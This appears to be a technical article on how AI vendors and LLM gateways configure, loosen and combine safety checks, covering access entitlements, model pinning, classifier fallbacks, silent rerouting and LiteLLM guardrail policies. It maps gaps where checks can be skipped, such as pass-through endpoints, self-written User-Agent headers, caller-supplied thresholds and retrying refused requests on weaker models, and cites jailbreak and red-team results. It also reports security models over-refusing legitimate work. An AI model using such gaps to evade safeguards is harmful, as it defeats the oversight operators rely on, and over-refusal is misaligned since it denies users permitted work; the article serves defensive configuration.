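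The same announcement offered customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans more limited access to Mythos 5. They can run it inside Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Limiting the model to one kind of task leaves less room for misuse than giving customers a key that lets them send any prompt.

A separate model name makes an exception easy to see, because anyone who reads the request will find the name Mythos in it. With Daybreak, a request to GPT-6 Sol that omits the field may look the same with or without reduced refusals. OpenAI's access through Amazon Bedrock is closer to Anthropic's approach, since Daybreak Blue has its own model name there.

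### Permissions in the rules that models learn

Vendors also write permissions into the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should treat instructions from Anthropic, from users, and from operators, which are the businesses and developers that build products on Claude. An operator can restrict what users can unlock or expand it, for example by telling Claude to believe what they say about their occupation. But it can't give users more trust than it has, and Anthropic's limits apply to everyone. The constitution also tells Claude to be more wary of instructions that loosen its behaviour than of instructions to be more careful.

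OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. Within OpenAI's limits, a developer can restrict what users may change or let them choose. The API has a separate type of message for each party, so the model can tell a developer's instructions from a user's.

Both documents apply the principle that nobody can grant more than they hold. Similarly, an AWS session policy can narrow a role's permissions but not add to them, and a Daybreak account owner can pass on only what OpenAI has approved. People can grant a permission they don't use themselves, so an account owner who never does security work can still enable Daybreak for the people who do.

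Software can enforce this principle exactly. If an organisation without Red approval requests "daybreak_red", the API rejects the request every time. But if a user tells the model that the developer has lifted the rules, the result depends on how reliably its training makes it resist such claims.

OpenAI's 2026 measurements show models refusing both too much and too little. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security customers, but the model completed only 57.3% of the requests in the test of advanced security work, and researchers complained of persistent refusals. Astra, in contrast, failed to refuse about one in twelve of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's set. These tests didn't specifically measure how well models follow an operator's permissions, but they suggest that training alone can't reproduce a permission precisely.

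The hospital could write in its system prompt that the assistant's users are psychiatrists and may discuss self-harm in clinical detail. This might reduce the model's own refusals, but the host's filter would still block the same notes. The vendor also can't tell from the prompt whether the statement is true, so the hospital should add it only when its own login system has confirmed that the user is a psychiatrist.

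### Who can get approval

Vetting tends to favour large organisations, which have account managers, legal departments and staff to fill in forms. Before Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic sent a preview version to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot. OpenAI doesn't take applications for Daybreak Red from individuals.

The objection applies most strongly to Microsoft, because eligibility there depends largely on the customer's commercial relationship. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a startup that had to process sensitive material for its work. The company had already set its filters to block only high-risk content, but they still blocked a prompt it considered harmless. Microsoft rejected its application for modified guardrails, and the only reason it gave was the word "Unmanaged", which has nothing to do with whether the request was safe.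 Microsoft also said it wasn't accepting applications to become a managed customer. This is one company's account, but Microsoft's documentation had described the same restriction five months earlier.

Some people who ask for an exception may not need one. JDA (2026) posted *Azure AI Foundry Agent* on the same forum on behalf of a forensic engineering firm whose files describe forklift accidents and other workplace incidents. Microsoft's violence filter blocked searches of these files even though the firm had set every category to "LOW". Low is the strictest threshold on Microsoft's severity scale. If the firm had mistaken it for the loosest, it could have changed the threshold to high without anyone's approval. The Microsoft moderator who replied didn't raise this possibility and said there was no public application form, although Microsoft's documentation links to one.

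Security researchers have faced delays too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models in August 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had no clear timeline for its wider access programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A slow approval process can leave defenders worse off even if everyone who deserves access eventually gets it, because attackers don't wait for approval.

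The vendors have tried to widen access. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software and operators of critical infrastructure to ask for subsidised use. Anthropic has announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits lower the cost but don't help applicants pass the vetting, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee credit applicants access to its models.

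Small organisations can also benefit without holding an entitlement. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a programme in which security companies build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services. A small clinic could have one of these companies check its systems. The same arrangement would work less well for psychiatric notes, because the clinic would have to share its patients' records with another business.

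### Stolen keys and shared access

An approved account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to verify their identity and register at least one physical security key. They can lose their approval if they turn off their account's advanced security settings, and turning the settings back on doesn't restore it. They have to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success.

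OpenAI requires organisations with Red access to use single sign-on, which lets the employer control logins centrally. This protects people's logins, but a program usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of text that works for anyone who copies it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires a list of approved network addresses, which makes a copied key much less useful. Its onboarding guide doesn't set this requirement for the other Daybreak models, so a tenant should ask whether it can restrict keys for those models in the same way.

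OpenAI also monitors use after approval. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If an organisation sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can suspend just the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. A hospital that shares one key among 40 programs and sends no identifiers could therefore lose access for all 40 because of one misused account.

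The vendor can also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the people affected, and asked them to apply again. Anyone whose work depends on an entitlement needs a way to continue with the standard checks if they lose it.

### Keeping an exception small

A narrower entitlement reduces the damage a stolen key or careless holder can do. OpenAI ties its approval for Blue to a particular person or service, project, model and product. A narrow entitlement is also easier to vet, because the reviewer has to judge only one use of the model. Vendors could reasonably ask for less evidence in these cases, which would help applicants who can't produce as much paperwork as a large company.

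Requiring an explicit field in each request that needs the exception reduces exposure further. Suppose one of the hospital group's 40 programs holds an entitlement, all the programs send equal numbers of requests, and one in 20 of that program's requests needs the looser check. If the program sets the field only on those requests, the exception applies to one in 800 of the group's requests, compared with one in 40 if it applies by default. The field protects against accidents but not theft, because a thief with the right key can also fill it in.

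An expiry date ends exceptions that are no longer needed. OpenAI's guides describe several ways to lose Daybreak access, but no fixed term after which every holder has to renew. A hospital can set its own term. If an exception lapses overnight, the assistant may start refusing notes, so the security team should warn the holder some weeks ahead. Withdrawal isn't instant, since changes to a Daybreak project can need about 15 minutes to take effect.

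Review can continue while the entitlement is in use. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope before it runs, and to pause ambiguous or risky changes until a person approves them. The entitlement covers what the holder said it would do, but an agent may attempt something else.

For psychiatry, the security team could allow the high threshold only for the program that summarises notes, keep the patient-data check on, and require a psychiatrist and a member of the security team to renew the exception every six months. On Foundry, the team would also have to keep the looser guardrail in a separate resource that the billing program can't access.

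## How the choice of model changes the checks

An entitlement is a deliberate loosening of a check, but a developer can also change the checks by accident when changing the model named in a request. Vendors attach many of their checks to particular models, so if the psychiatry program's developers switch to a cheaper model, the vendor's checks may change. The hospital group's guardrail would stay the same.

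A model pin is a setting that fixes which model or version serves a request. Because some checks depend on the model, whoever sets the pin also chooses those checks. In most organisations that person is probably a developer thinking about cost and quality, and the security team may not hear about the choice.

### Checks that belong to a model

In November 2026, Anthropic listed six Claude models with classifiers that can decline a request: Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The older Opus 4.8 wasn't on the list, so a program that moves to it from Fable 5 gets different checks. Opus models do have their own safety systems, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

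OpenAI ties checks to models too. Its *Safety checks* describes a penalty specific to GPT-5. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends its access to that model. In the API, OpenAI applies extra safeguards to models it rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use that involves tools, and this monitoring requires significant computing power. One reason to limit a check to certain models is the computing it requires, and another is that a more capable model can do more damage.

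People talk about "pinning the version" when they mean settings that fix quite different things:

| Kind of pin | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | GPT-5.6, which includes Sol, Terra and Luna | Which member of the family answers, and so which checks run |
| Moving alias | A name that the vendor can point to a newer version | The version behind the name |
| Dated snapshot | gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 | The classifiers and monitors around the model |
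| Guardrail version | A numbered version of a Bedrock guardrail | The model, the vendor's checks and the classifiers AWS runs |

Models in the same family can have different safety checks. In June 2026, OpenAI ran additional cybersecurity and biology checks on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not on Luna, which was faster and less capable. If an account had recently sent many requests that looked risky, OpenAI could run the additional checks on all its requests to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. A security team that approved "GPT-5.6" had therefore approved two models with these checks and one without them. OpenAI also let users retry a delayed request on Luna, but warned that this did not bypass its other safeguards. By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned that option.

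An alias can point to different models for different customers, as well as at different times. For its cyber models, OpenAI warns that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved. Two of the hospital's projects could therefore request the same alias and reach different models.

### Retrying on another Claude model

Anthropic's classifiers have three refusal categories besides "cyber" and "bio". The "frontier_llm" category covers help with developing competing AI models, "reasoning_extraction" covers attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and "general_harms" covers everything else under the usage policy.

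A caller can use the "fallbacks" field to have Anthropic retry a refused request within the same API call. If the caller sets the field to "default", Anthropic uses the model it recommends for that category of refusal. If it recommends none, as with reasoning extraction, the refusal stands. The caller can instead list up to three models for Anthropic to try in order, but each must be on Anthropic's published list of permitted targets for the requested model. Anthropic doesn't offer these retries for Haiku 5.5, so its callers have to handle them in their own code.

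The "default" setting works much like a moving alias, because a caller that chooses it gets new fallback recommendations automatically. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's servers could fall back only to Opus 4.8 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). In its apps, Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A caller using "default" can't look up the routing in advance, because Anthropic doesn't publish it for each model. Naming fallback models instead lets the caller keep one it has tested, but the caller then has to maintain the list.

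Anthropic switches to a fallback model only when a safety classifier declines the request. If the requested model is overloaded, the caller gets an ordinary error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the caller gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly. A program that is likely to get many refusals therefore needs enough capacity on both models.

When Fable 5 launched, developers could not turn on fallback for a whole account. Bricken and colleagues told them to set it on every request, and warned that features such as a "retry" button often build their own requests and can leave it out. When several agents work on one job, only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the fallback model. The agents may then run on two models with different checks, even though the developer chose only one model.

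For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered, if they still include the fallback field. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. To recognise the conversation, it stores the model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far, but not the text itself.

Sticky routing avoids an attempt that would probably fail, since the refused text is still in the conversation and would trigger the classifier again. But after one flagged question, the harmless questions that follow also go to a less capable model. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so a developer has to be ready for either model to answer.

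In Claude's own apps, switching is on by default, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If the user turns switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything the app remembers about the user, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch.

Anthropic has also used pricing as a safeguard. At Fable 5's launch, it didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September 2026, it was charging for these refusals in the biology, competing-model and reasoning-extraction categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these categories because it had measured few false positives in them. A refused cybersecurity request is still free if no output has arrived, which suggests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks harmless requests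 more often.

### One model name, two classifiers

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Using a very broad classifier let the company release the model weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have, but it also meant that people asking about their blood tests got answers from a weaker model.

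In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

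The 85% figure counts fallbacks. It doesn't measure how many of the remaining 15% are mistakes or how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, which is reassuring but less exact.

The update didn't change the model's name. Suppose the hospital had pinned Fable 5 with a fallback to Opus 5, and 1,000 medical questions a week fell back before the update. If the hospital's traffic resembled Anthropic's tests, about 150 would fall back afterwards, and Fable 5 would answer the other 850. Most of those questions would move to a different model without the hospital changing anything. The answers would probably be better, but nobody at the hospital would have tested them.

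Anthropic says the update reached its own platform and apps on August 6, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow. For a while, the same question about lab results could pass the classifier on one host and fail it on another, even though the model name was the same.

### When OpenAI overrode the pin

With Anthropic's API, the caller has to request a fallback. OpenAI made that decision itself for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released on February 5, 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) warned that OpenAI might automatically route requests with elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2. Users who thought OpenAI had misjudged their requests could report the problem or apply for trusted access.

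The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI found these requests. A fast classifier first checked whether a text was about cybersecurity. If it was, a slower reasoning model assessed whether the text was harmful or a high-risk mixture of defensive and offensive work. OpenAI tuned the system to catch as much as possible and accepted more mistakes. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. For responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%.

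Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases, so these percentages don't show how often OpenAI rerouted someone by mistake. But they help explain why OpenAI might reroute requests rather than refuse them. If most flags are wrong, a developer is better off with an answer from a slightly weaker model than with no answer.

The developer also needs to know when a request has been rerouted to a different model. On February 12, a Codex subscriber posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on Hacker News. Codex had become much slower that afternoon and felt different, so the subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 snapshot had answered. A follow-up in the thread reported the same problem again, even after verification through OpenAI's trusted access page.

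In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a statement that OpenAI planned to notify people in all its Codex products when it rerouted them. OpenAI had announced the rerouting publicly from the first day, but it apparently hadn't yet built a way to tell users when it was happening to them. A developer who didn't know they were being rerouted might have blamed their own code for the drop in quality, and wouldn't have known to appeal.

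OpenAI's current API documentation doesn't describe rerouting requests to another model. As of November 2026, if OpenAI suspends access over suspicious cybersecurity activity, requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". Organisations whose agreement with OpenAI says it retains none of their data can also get this error for a single request. An error is more disruptive than an answer from another model, but it ensures that only the chosen model ever answers.

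Codex has separate safeguards. In June, when OpenAI introduced the option to retry on Luna, it promised that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control". The promise covered only that control, so it didn't rule out rerouting by other means.

### Whether a weaker model is a safe choice

Both companies have sent requests that they considered too risky for one model to another. The case for doing so has three steps:

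1. The vendor sets each model's safeguards to match what the model can do.
2. The second model can do less than the first in the area of the refused request.
3. So the second model needs fewer safeguards in that area, and can take the request without adding much risk.

If this is right, it helps answer a question that the test for opt-outs left open: whether a caller who switches to a slightly older model is getting "the same service". A caller who wants a blood test explained loses very little by switching, while one who wants help with a pathogen loses the ability that the check was meant to guard. The switch is therefore close to an opt-out for harmless requests but a poor substitute for one when the request is dangerous, which is what a vendor would want.

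The first step applies much better to weapons and cyberattacks than to other harms. A weak model can reveal a patient's name as easily as a strong one. It can also say something dangerous to a person who is thinking about suicide, and may handle the conversation worse. If a filter blocks a message for either reason, the hospital gains no safety by sending it to a less capable model without the filter. The same is true of attempts to extract a model's reasoning, where the check protects the vendor. This may be why Anthropic recommends no fallback for these attempts and tells developers to change the prompt instead.

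Safeguards also tend to change in jumps while ability changes gradually, so two models with rather similar abilities can have very different checks if they fall on either side of a threshold. OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had "High" cyber capability, so as a precaution it treated the model as its first at that level. The closely related GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached that level because it couldn't carry out operations consistently enough.

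In an earlier case, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advised callers whose requests were blocked to retry on Sonnet 4, which had different safety measures. The filters were meant to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but encoded text, such as the identifiers in a software project's history, could also trigger them. The advice was harmless when the filters had made this kind of mistake, but when a request really did concern a weapon, the advice was safe only if Sonnet 4 was less able to help than Sonnet 4.5.

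The second step is a claim about measurements, and for GPT-5.2 the measurements conflict. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's own tests, and the rest from Irregular, a security lab that tested the models for OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles ("capture the flag") | 77.6% | 67.7% |
| Simulated attacks on whole networks | 80% | 47% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 86% | 100% |
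| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 53% | 53% |

OpenAI's 47% makes GPT-5.2 look weaker than it was. OpenAI gives no result for GPT-5.2 on four of the 15 test scenarios, and these are counted as failures in the percentage. On the other eleven, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in ten and GPT-5.2 in seven. Irregular's comparison is also flawed, because Irregular ran the two models in different software, which can affect scores a great deal.

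GPT-5.2 was probably worse at long, multi-step operations, which were OpenAI's main concern. There is much less evidence that it was worse at a single task, such as finding one vulnerability. A vendor that relies on the second step should therefore test the fallback model on the kind of request it will receive, rather than assume from an overall ranking that it is weaker.

A weaker second model may still be capable enough to need the check, and it may be easier to persuade to help an attacker. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far less often than the stronger Astra, so an attacker might get more help from Sol. The February rerouting had less of this problem, if any, because GPT-5.2 followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy slightly more reliably than GPT-5.3-Codex.

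When a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, Anthropic passes the partial answer to the fallback model, which continues from it. This reveals nothing new to the caller, who has already received that text, but it lets the weaker model build on the stronger model's work. If the caller doesn't use streaming, Anthropic discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts over.

Someone could also divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex and calls it under-studied. Checks that are matched to each model's abilities and cover one request at a time may miss a project spread over many requests and more than one model.

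Anthropic's list of permitted targets addresses some of this, because Anthropic has measured both models and decides which pairs are acceptable. But the list applies only to retries that Anthropic's servers make. A caller can always send the refused text as a new request to any model its key can access, so each of those models needs checks that are adequate on their own.

### Freezing a version

A hospital that has tested its assistant on several hundred psychiatric notes would like next month's results to match this month's. Pinning a dated snapshot of the model helps, because the model and the refusals it learned in training should then stay the same. If the summaries suddenly get worse, the developers can check their own changes first.

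On Amazon Bedrock, a tenant can also freeze a guardrail by saving it as a numbered version, which nobody can edit. If a colleague then loosens a threshold in the working draft, the change doesn't affect programs that use the numbered version. This matters most for a guardrail that a central team enforces on every account. But corrections don't take effect automatically either. The security team has to create a new version and then change the policy to name it. If it forgets the second step, the old guardrail keeps running.

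A numbered version of an AWS guardrail freezes only the tenant's settings, since AWS keeps updating the classifiers. Google doesn't update the adjustable filters of Gemini versions it has already released, so pinning a Gemini version pins those filters too. Fixed filters make results easier to reproduce, but if someone finds a weakness in one, the tenant may have to move to a newer model to get a better filter.

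Tests of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards show how much a safety check could miss if it were never updated. OpenAI paid for 3,526 hours of attempts to get past the reasoning model that judged cybersecurity requests. In the first campaign, testers found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six harmful requests OpenAI had supplied. In the second, they confirmed 132 cases that the reasoning model should have blocked but didn't. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI said it would fix the gaps from its own campaigns step by step, but a customer allowed to stay on February's version could have kept all of those gaps open.

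This is a strong reason for vendors not to let callers freeze checks against serious misuse, because the people with the most to gain from an outdated classifier are the ones it was meant to stop. A tenant's own guardrail is different because the tenant wants it to work well. The hospital, for example, can safely keep using its current self-harm filter for a few weeks while it tests the next version.

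The hospital can at least detect changes in the checks it can't freeze. It could send the model the same set of test notes every week, including some that the filters should block. If the number of blocked notes jumps from 5 to 30 out of 200 while the hospital's settings stay the same, someone else has changed something. The test should also record which model answered each request, since a fallback can make a classifier's update look like a change in the model.

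A developer can pin a model only until the provider retires it. A subscriber complained in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions* that OpenAI had removed GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex on June 2, 2026, about four months after releasing it. The subscriber's main objection was that the newer GPT-5.5 used up the plan's allowance about three times as fast. A developer who has to switch models gets the new model's training and checks at the same time, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused a new refusal.

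## Gateways in front of several vendors

Switching vendors changes even more checks than switching models, because each vendor has its own classifiers, settings and rules for combining them. Suppose the hospital group uses Claude to summarise notes, a GPT model to answer billing questions and Gemini to read scanned letters. The security team could set up patient-data protection separately for each vendor, or set it up once in a gateway in front of all three.

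NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM* explains that an application using the open-source gateway LiteLLM calls a single address, and the gateway sends the request to the vendor the tenant has configured for that model. The gateway also keeps the tenant's vendor keys and spending records in one place. The paid version can keep separate logs for each team and reject requests that lack required information.

### The limits of a gateway's authority

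A gateway can add checks, change the text, refuse a request or send it to a different model. It can't remove a vendor's checks, because the vendor runs them on its own machines after the request leaves the gateway. But the vendor treats the gateway as a caller, so the gateway can use any option the vendor gives callers. For example, a gateway could set OpenAI's image filter to "low" on every request, or remove that setting so programs always get the default.

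Let G be the set of requests that the gateway blocks whichever model they name, and let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the sets that the three vendors block. A request to the first vendor fails if it is in G or V₁. If a program can choose any of the three vendors, the only requests it can't get answered at all are those in

G ∪ (V₁ ∩ V₂ ∩ V₃)

Adding a fourth vendor can shrink the part in brackets but can't enlarge it, so the more vendors a tenant offers its programs, the less it can rely on the vendors' checks. The set G stays the same, so if the hospital wants a check to apply to all its AI use, it has to put the check in the gateway.

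A gateway's checks cover only requests that pass through it. NeuralTrust, which sells a guardrail for LiteLLM, warns that the guardrail doesn't cover traffic sent directly to a vendor. The usual remedy is to keep the vendors' keys in the gateway and give each program a key that works only there. However, LiteLLM also lets teams bring their own vendor keys, and a team that has its own key can use it without the gateway.

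### Guardrails that run by default

LiteLLM calls a single check a guardrail and a group of them a policy. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, a guardrail that an administrator sets to "default_on" runs even if the caller names a different guardrail or sends an empty list. In an older copy of LiteLLM's source code, the gateway reads this setting first and reads the caller's list only if the setting is off.

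A guardrail that isn't on by default runs only if a request names it or an administrator has attached it to something, such as a key or a model. Fiddler, another company whose checks plug into LiteLLM, points out that leaving "default_on" out of the configuration has the same effect as setting it to "false". Its guardrail then receives no text from requests that don't name it.

LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrails* describes an earlier design that gave callers more power. A caller could switch off a default guardrail for one request by writing "false" next to its name. An administrator could prevent this by setting "modify_guardrails" to false for the caller's team, and the gateway would then reject any attempt with a 403 (forbidden) error. The current documentation still includes this lock. It applies to switching guardrails on as well as off, so a locked team may also be unable to add a check through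 the request.

A guardrail that is "default on" may not be able to block every request. An administrator can limit it to streamed responses, which lets a program skip it by asking for the whole answer at once. An administrator can also make the mode depend on the User-Agent header, in which a program states its own name. LiteLLM's example blocks violations by default but only logs them for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Because the program writes this header, it can influence how the gateway treats it, just as callers can when they label their own text.

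With a paid licence, a caller can also send parameters to a guardrail, such as a "success_threshold" of 0.9. If the service behind the guardrail accepts a looser threshold from the request, the caller can weaken a check it can't switch off.

Attaching a guardrail to a single model can also go wrong. LiteLLM suggests this for a tenant that runs one model on its own machines and wants to keep personal information from a second model hosted by a vendor. But its sample configuration attaches a text moderation check to the hosted model, and that check runs after the call, when the vendor already has the text. The sample also defines a check for personal information but doesn't attach it to either model.

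### Policies and their order

An administrator can attach a policy to all requests, or to particular teams, keys, tags or model names. Tags are labels stored with a key or team. Attaching a policy to a team or key requires a paid licence. When several policies match a request, LiteLLM runs them in the order given in LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies*:

1. Policies whose attachment has a priority number, lowest number first.
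2. Policies attached to all requests.
3. Policies attached to the team.
4. Policies attached to the key.
5. Policies attached to a tag.
6. Policies attached to the model name.
7. Policies that the caller names in the request, in the order given.

Every matching policy contributes its guardrails, and a later policy doesn't normally replace an earlier one. A caller that names a policy can therefore only add to the guardrails from the others.

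The order still matters when one guardrail masks text and another blocks it. Suppose the group's policy blocks any prompt that contains a patient's insurance number, and psychiatry's policy masks the number. In the usual order, the group's policy runs first and blocks the prompt. If somebody gives psychiatry's attachment a priority number, masking can run first, and the prompt then passes the group's policy. The vendor doesn't receive the number either way, but the psychiatrist gets an answer only if masking runs first.

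Policies can also inherit from one another. If a base policy masks patient data and filters toxic content, a "strict" policy can inherit both checks and add one for prompt injection, while a "relaxed" policy can remove the toxicity filter and keep the masking.

LiteLLM's documentation conflicts about what such a removal achieves. In one example, a baseline policy with masking and an injection check applies to all requests, and an internal testing team has a second policy that inherits the baseline and removes masking. The documentation says this team gets only the injection check. But if every matching policy contributes its guardrails, the baseline still applies to the team and still contributes masking:

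{masking, injection} ∪ {injection} = {masking, injection}

A team's policy can undo the baseline if the example is right, but if the additive rule is right, the removal has no effect while the baseline also applies. LiteLLM has a test page that lists the guardrails for a given team, key, tag and model, and an administrator should check it before relying on either reading.

A documented way to replace the baseline is to mark its attachment as "default". LiteLLM then skips it whenever an ordinary attachment matches the request and that attachment's policy applies. This can drop a check by accident. If the hospital marks its patient-data policy as a default and somebody later attaches an audit-logging policy to one model, requests to that model are logged but no longer get the patient-data check.

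The combination rules have also changed. LiteLLM's *Verify Docker Image Signature*, mostly a list of changes in version 1.83.14, includes a fix that lets a team's guardrails run together with those from global policies. This suggests that one set could previously displace the other, so a tenant should repeat its tests after an upgrade.

A policy tied to model names can also miss a model that has two names, for example if the hospital offers the same Claude model through both Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock.

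### Letting a team out of a global guardrail

In April 2026, LiteLLM's *v1.83.10* added a setting that lets a team opt out of particular global guardrails. Psychiatry could use it to drop the group's self-harm filter but keep its patient-data check. On Foundry or Model Armor, psychiatry could do this only by copying the rest of the group's policy.

If only the gateway's administrators can change the team's settings, they decide whether the team can opt out. If the team's own administrator can change them too, every global guardrail is only a default for that team. It is unclear from the announcement which is true, so the hospital should log in as a team administrator and try to change the settings.

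The opt-out removes a filter completely, but psychiatry wanted a looser one. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* describes a way to provide one. A developer submits a guardrail for the team, and it starts running only when an administrator approves it. The review is useful even for a guardrail that only adds caution, because the guardrail sends the team's prompts to whatever address the developer supplied.

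That same month, a contributor fixed a naming error in a related setting, which turns off all global guardrails. CodSpeed's *fix(guardrails): use plural key in get_disable_global_guardrail*, a page from a service that tests software performance, records the change. Its title indicates that the code had been looking for "disable_global_guardrail", when the setting's name ended in "guardrails". A program that looks for a setting under the wrong name usually behaves as if nobody had set it. The guardrails therefore probably kept running for people an administrator had exempted, who would have noticed the unwanted blocks and complained.

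Misspelling a check's name is more dangerous in a setting that turns the check on than in one that turns it off, because the check doesn't run and nobody has a reason to complain. Since version 1.111.0, LiteLLM has refused to save an unknown guardrail name on a key or team. Its example is "aporia-pre-guardd", with an extra "d". LiteLLM checks only newly added names, so a key can still list a guardrail that somebody has since deleted.

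### Pass-through endpoints

A pass-through endpoint is a gateway address that forwards requests to another service in that service's own format. As of December 2025, according to LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints*, guardrails ran on these endpoints only if an administrator enabled them, an exception to the rule that a default guardrail runs on every request.

LiteLLM's example forwards requests to a Cohere service that ranks documents by their relevance to a question. If the hospital used this service to search psychiatric notes, its gateway would send the notes to Cohere without running the patient-data check.

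Once an administrator sets any guardrail on the endpoint, the guardrails for the organisation, team and key run there as well. The administrator can also limit a guardrail to certain fields of the request. In one of LiteLLM's examples, the guardrail checks only the "query" field. At the hospital, this setting would mean that the guardrail checks the psychiatrist's question but not the notes, which are in the "documents" field.

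The table below applies the opt-out test to LiteLLM, assuming that programs don't have their own vendor keys and can't change the gateway's settings. The gateway's administrators can opt out of everything in the table by changing the configuration.

| Arrangement | Can the calling program opt out? | Can the team's administrator? |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail runs only when a request names it | Yes, by leaving it out | Yes |
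| The guardrail is on by default for all requests | No, unless it accepts a looser threshold from the request | Yes, if allowed to edit the team's opt-outs |
| The guardrail is on by default but only logs for some User-Agent headers | Yes, because the program writes the header | Yes |
| A policy applies to all requests, and its attachment isn't marked "default" | No | Perhaps, through the team's opt-outs or a policy that removes the guardrail |
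| A policy applies to one model name | Yes, if another name reaches the same model | Yes, on the same condition |
| A pass-through endpoint to the same model has no guardrails | Yes | Yes |

### Routero's rule for tools

Routero, a gateway that appears to be built on LiteLLM, lets an administrator list which tools an agent may use and which are blocked. According to Routero's *Guardrails*, a tool on both lists stays blocked. This is the deny-overrides rule from XACML. The administrator also chooses whether a forbidden tool makes the whole request fail or is only removed from it.

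For other checks, Routero lets the caller name a guardrail in the request or a policy apply one automatically. Without such a policy, a caller can skip these checks by not naming a guardrail. Routero's documentation doesn't cover what happens when a policy applies one guardrail and the caller names another, so the rule for tools may not apply to content filters.

Routero runs its input checks before it adds search results or stored documents to the prompt, so the checks run on exactly what the caller wrote. But if the gateway then adds a patient's record from the hospital's document store, the record goes to the vendor without going through them. Routero's statement that the original personal information never leaves the gateway therefore seems to be true only for the text the caller sent.

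### Translating a policy between vendors

The hospital might prefer to write one policy in the gateway and have the gateway translate it into each vendor's settings. This is error-prone, partly because the scales run in different directions, with "high" being Microsoft's loosest threshold and Amazon's strictest. Many other filters use a number between 0 and 1. For example, LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features*, an older page, lists a default confidence threshold of 0.8 for Google's text moderation, where a lower number catches more.

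| Filter | What the setting measures | How to make it stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity | Move towards "low" |
| Amazon Bedrock | Confidence | Move towards "high" |
| Google Model Armor | Confidence | Move towards "low" |
| Google text moderation, through LiteLLM | Confidence, from 0 to 1 | Lower the number |
| Presidio, a detector of personal information, through LiteLLM or Routero | Confidence, from 0 to 1 | Lower the number |

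A program could easily reverse a scale, but it can't convert severity into confidence, even if the classifiers on both services judge every text correctly. For example, a plain insult may be mild but unmistakable, while a veiled threat may be grave but ambiguous.

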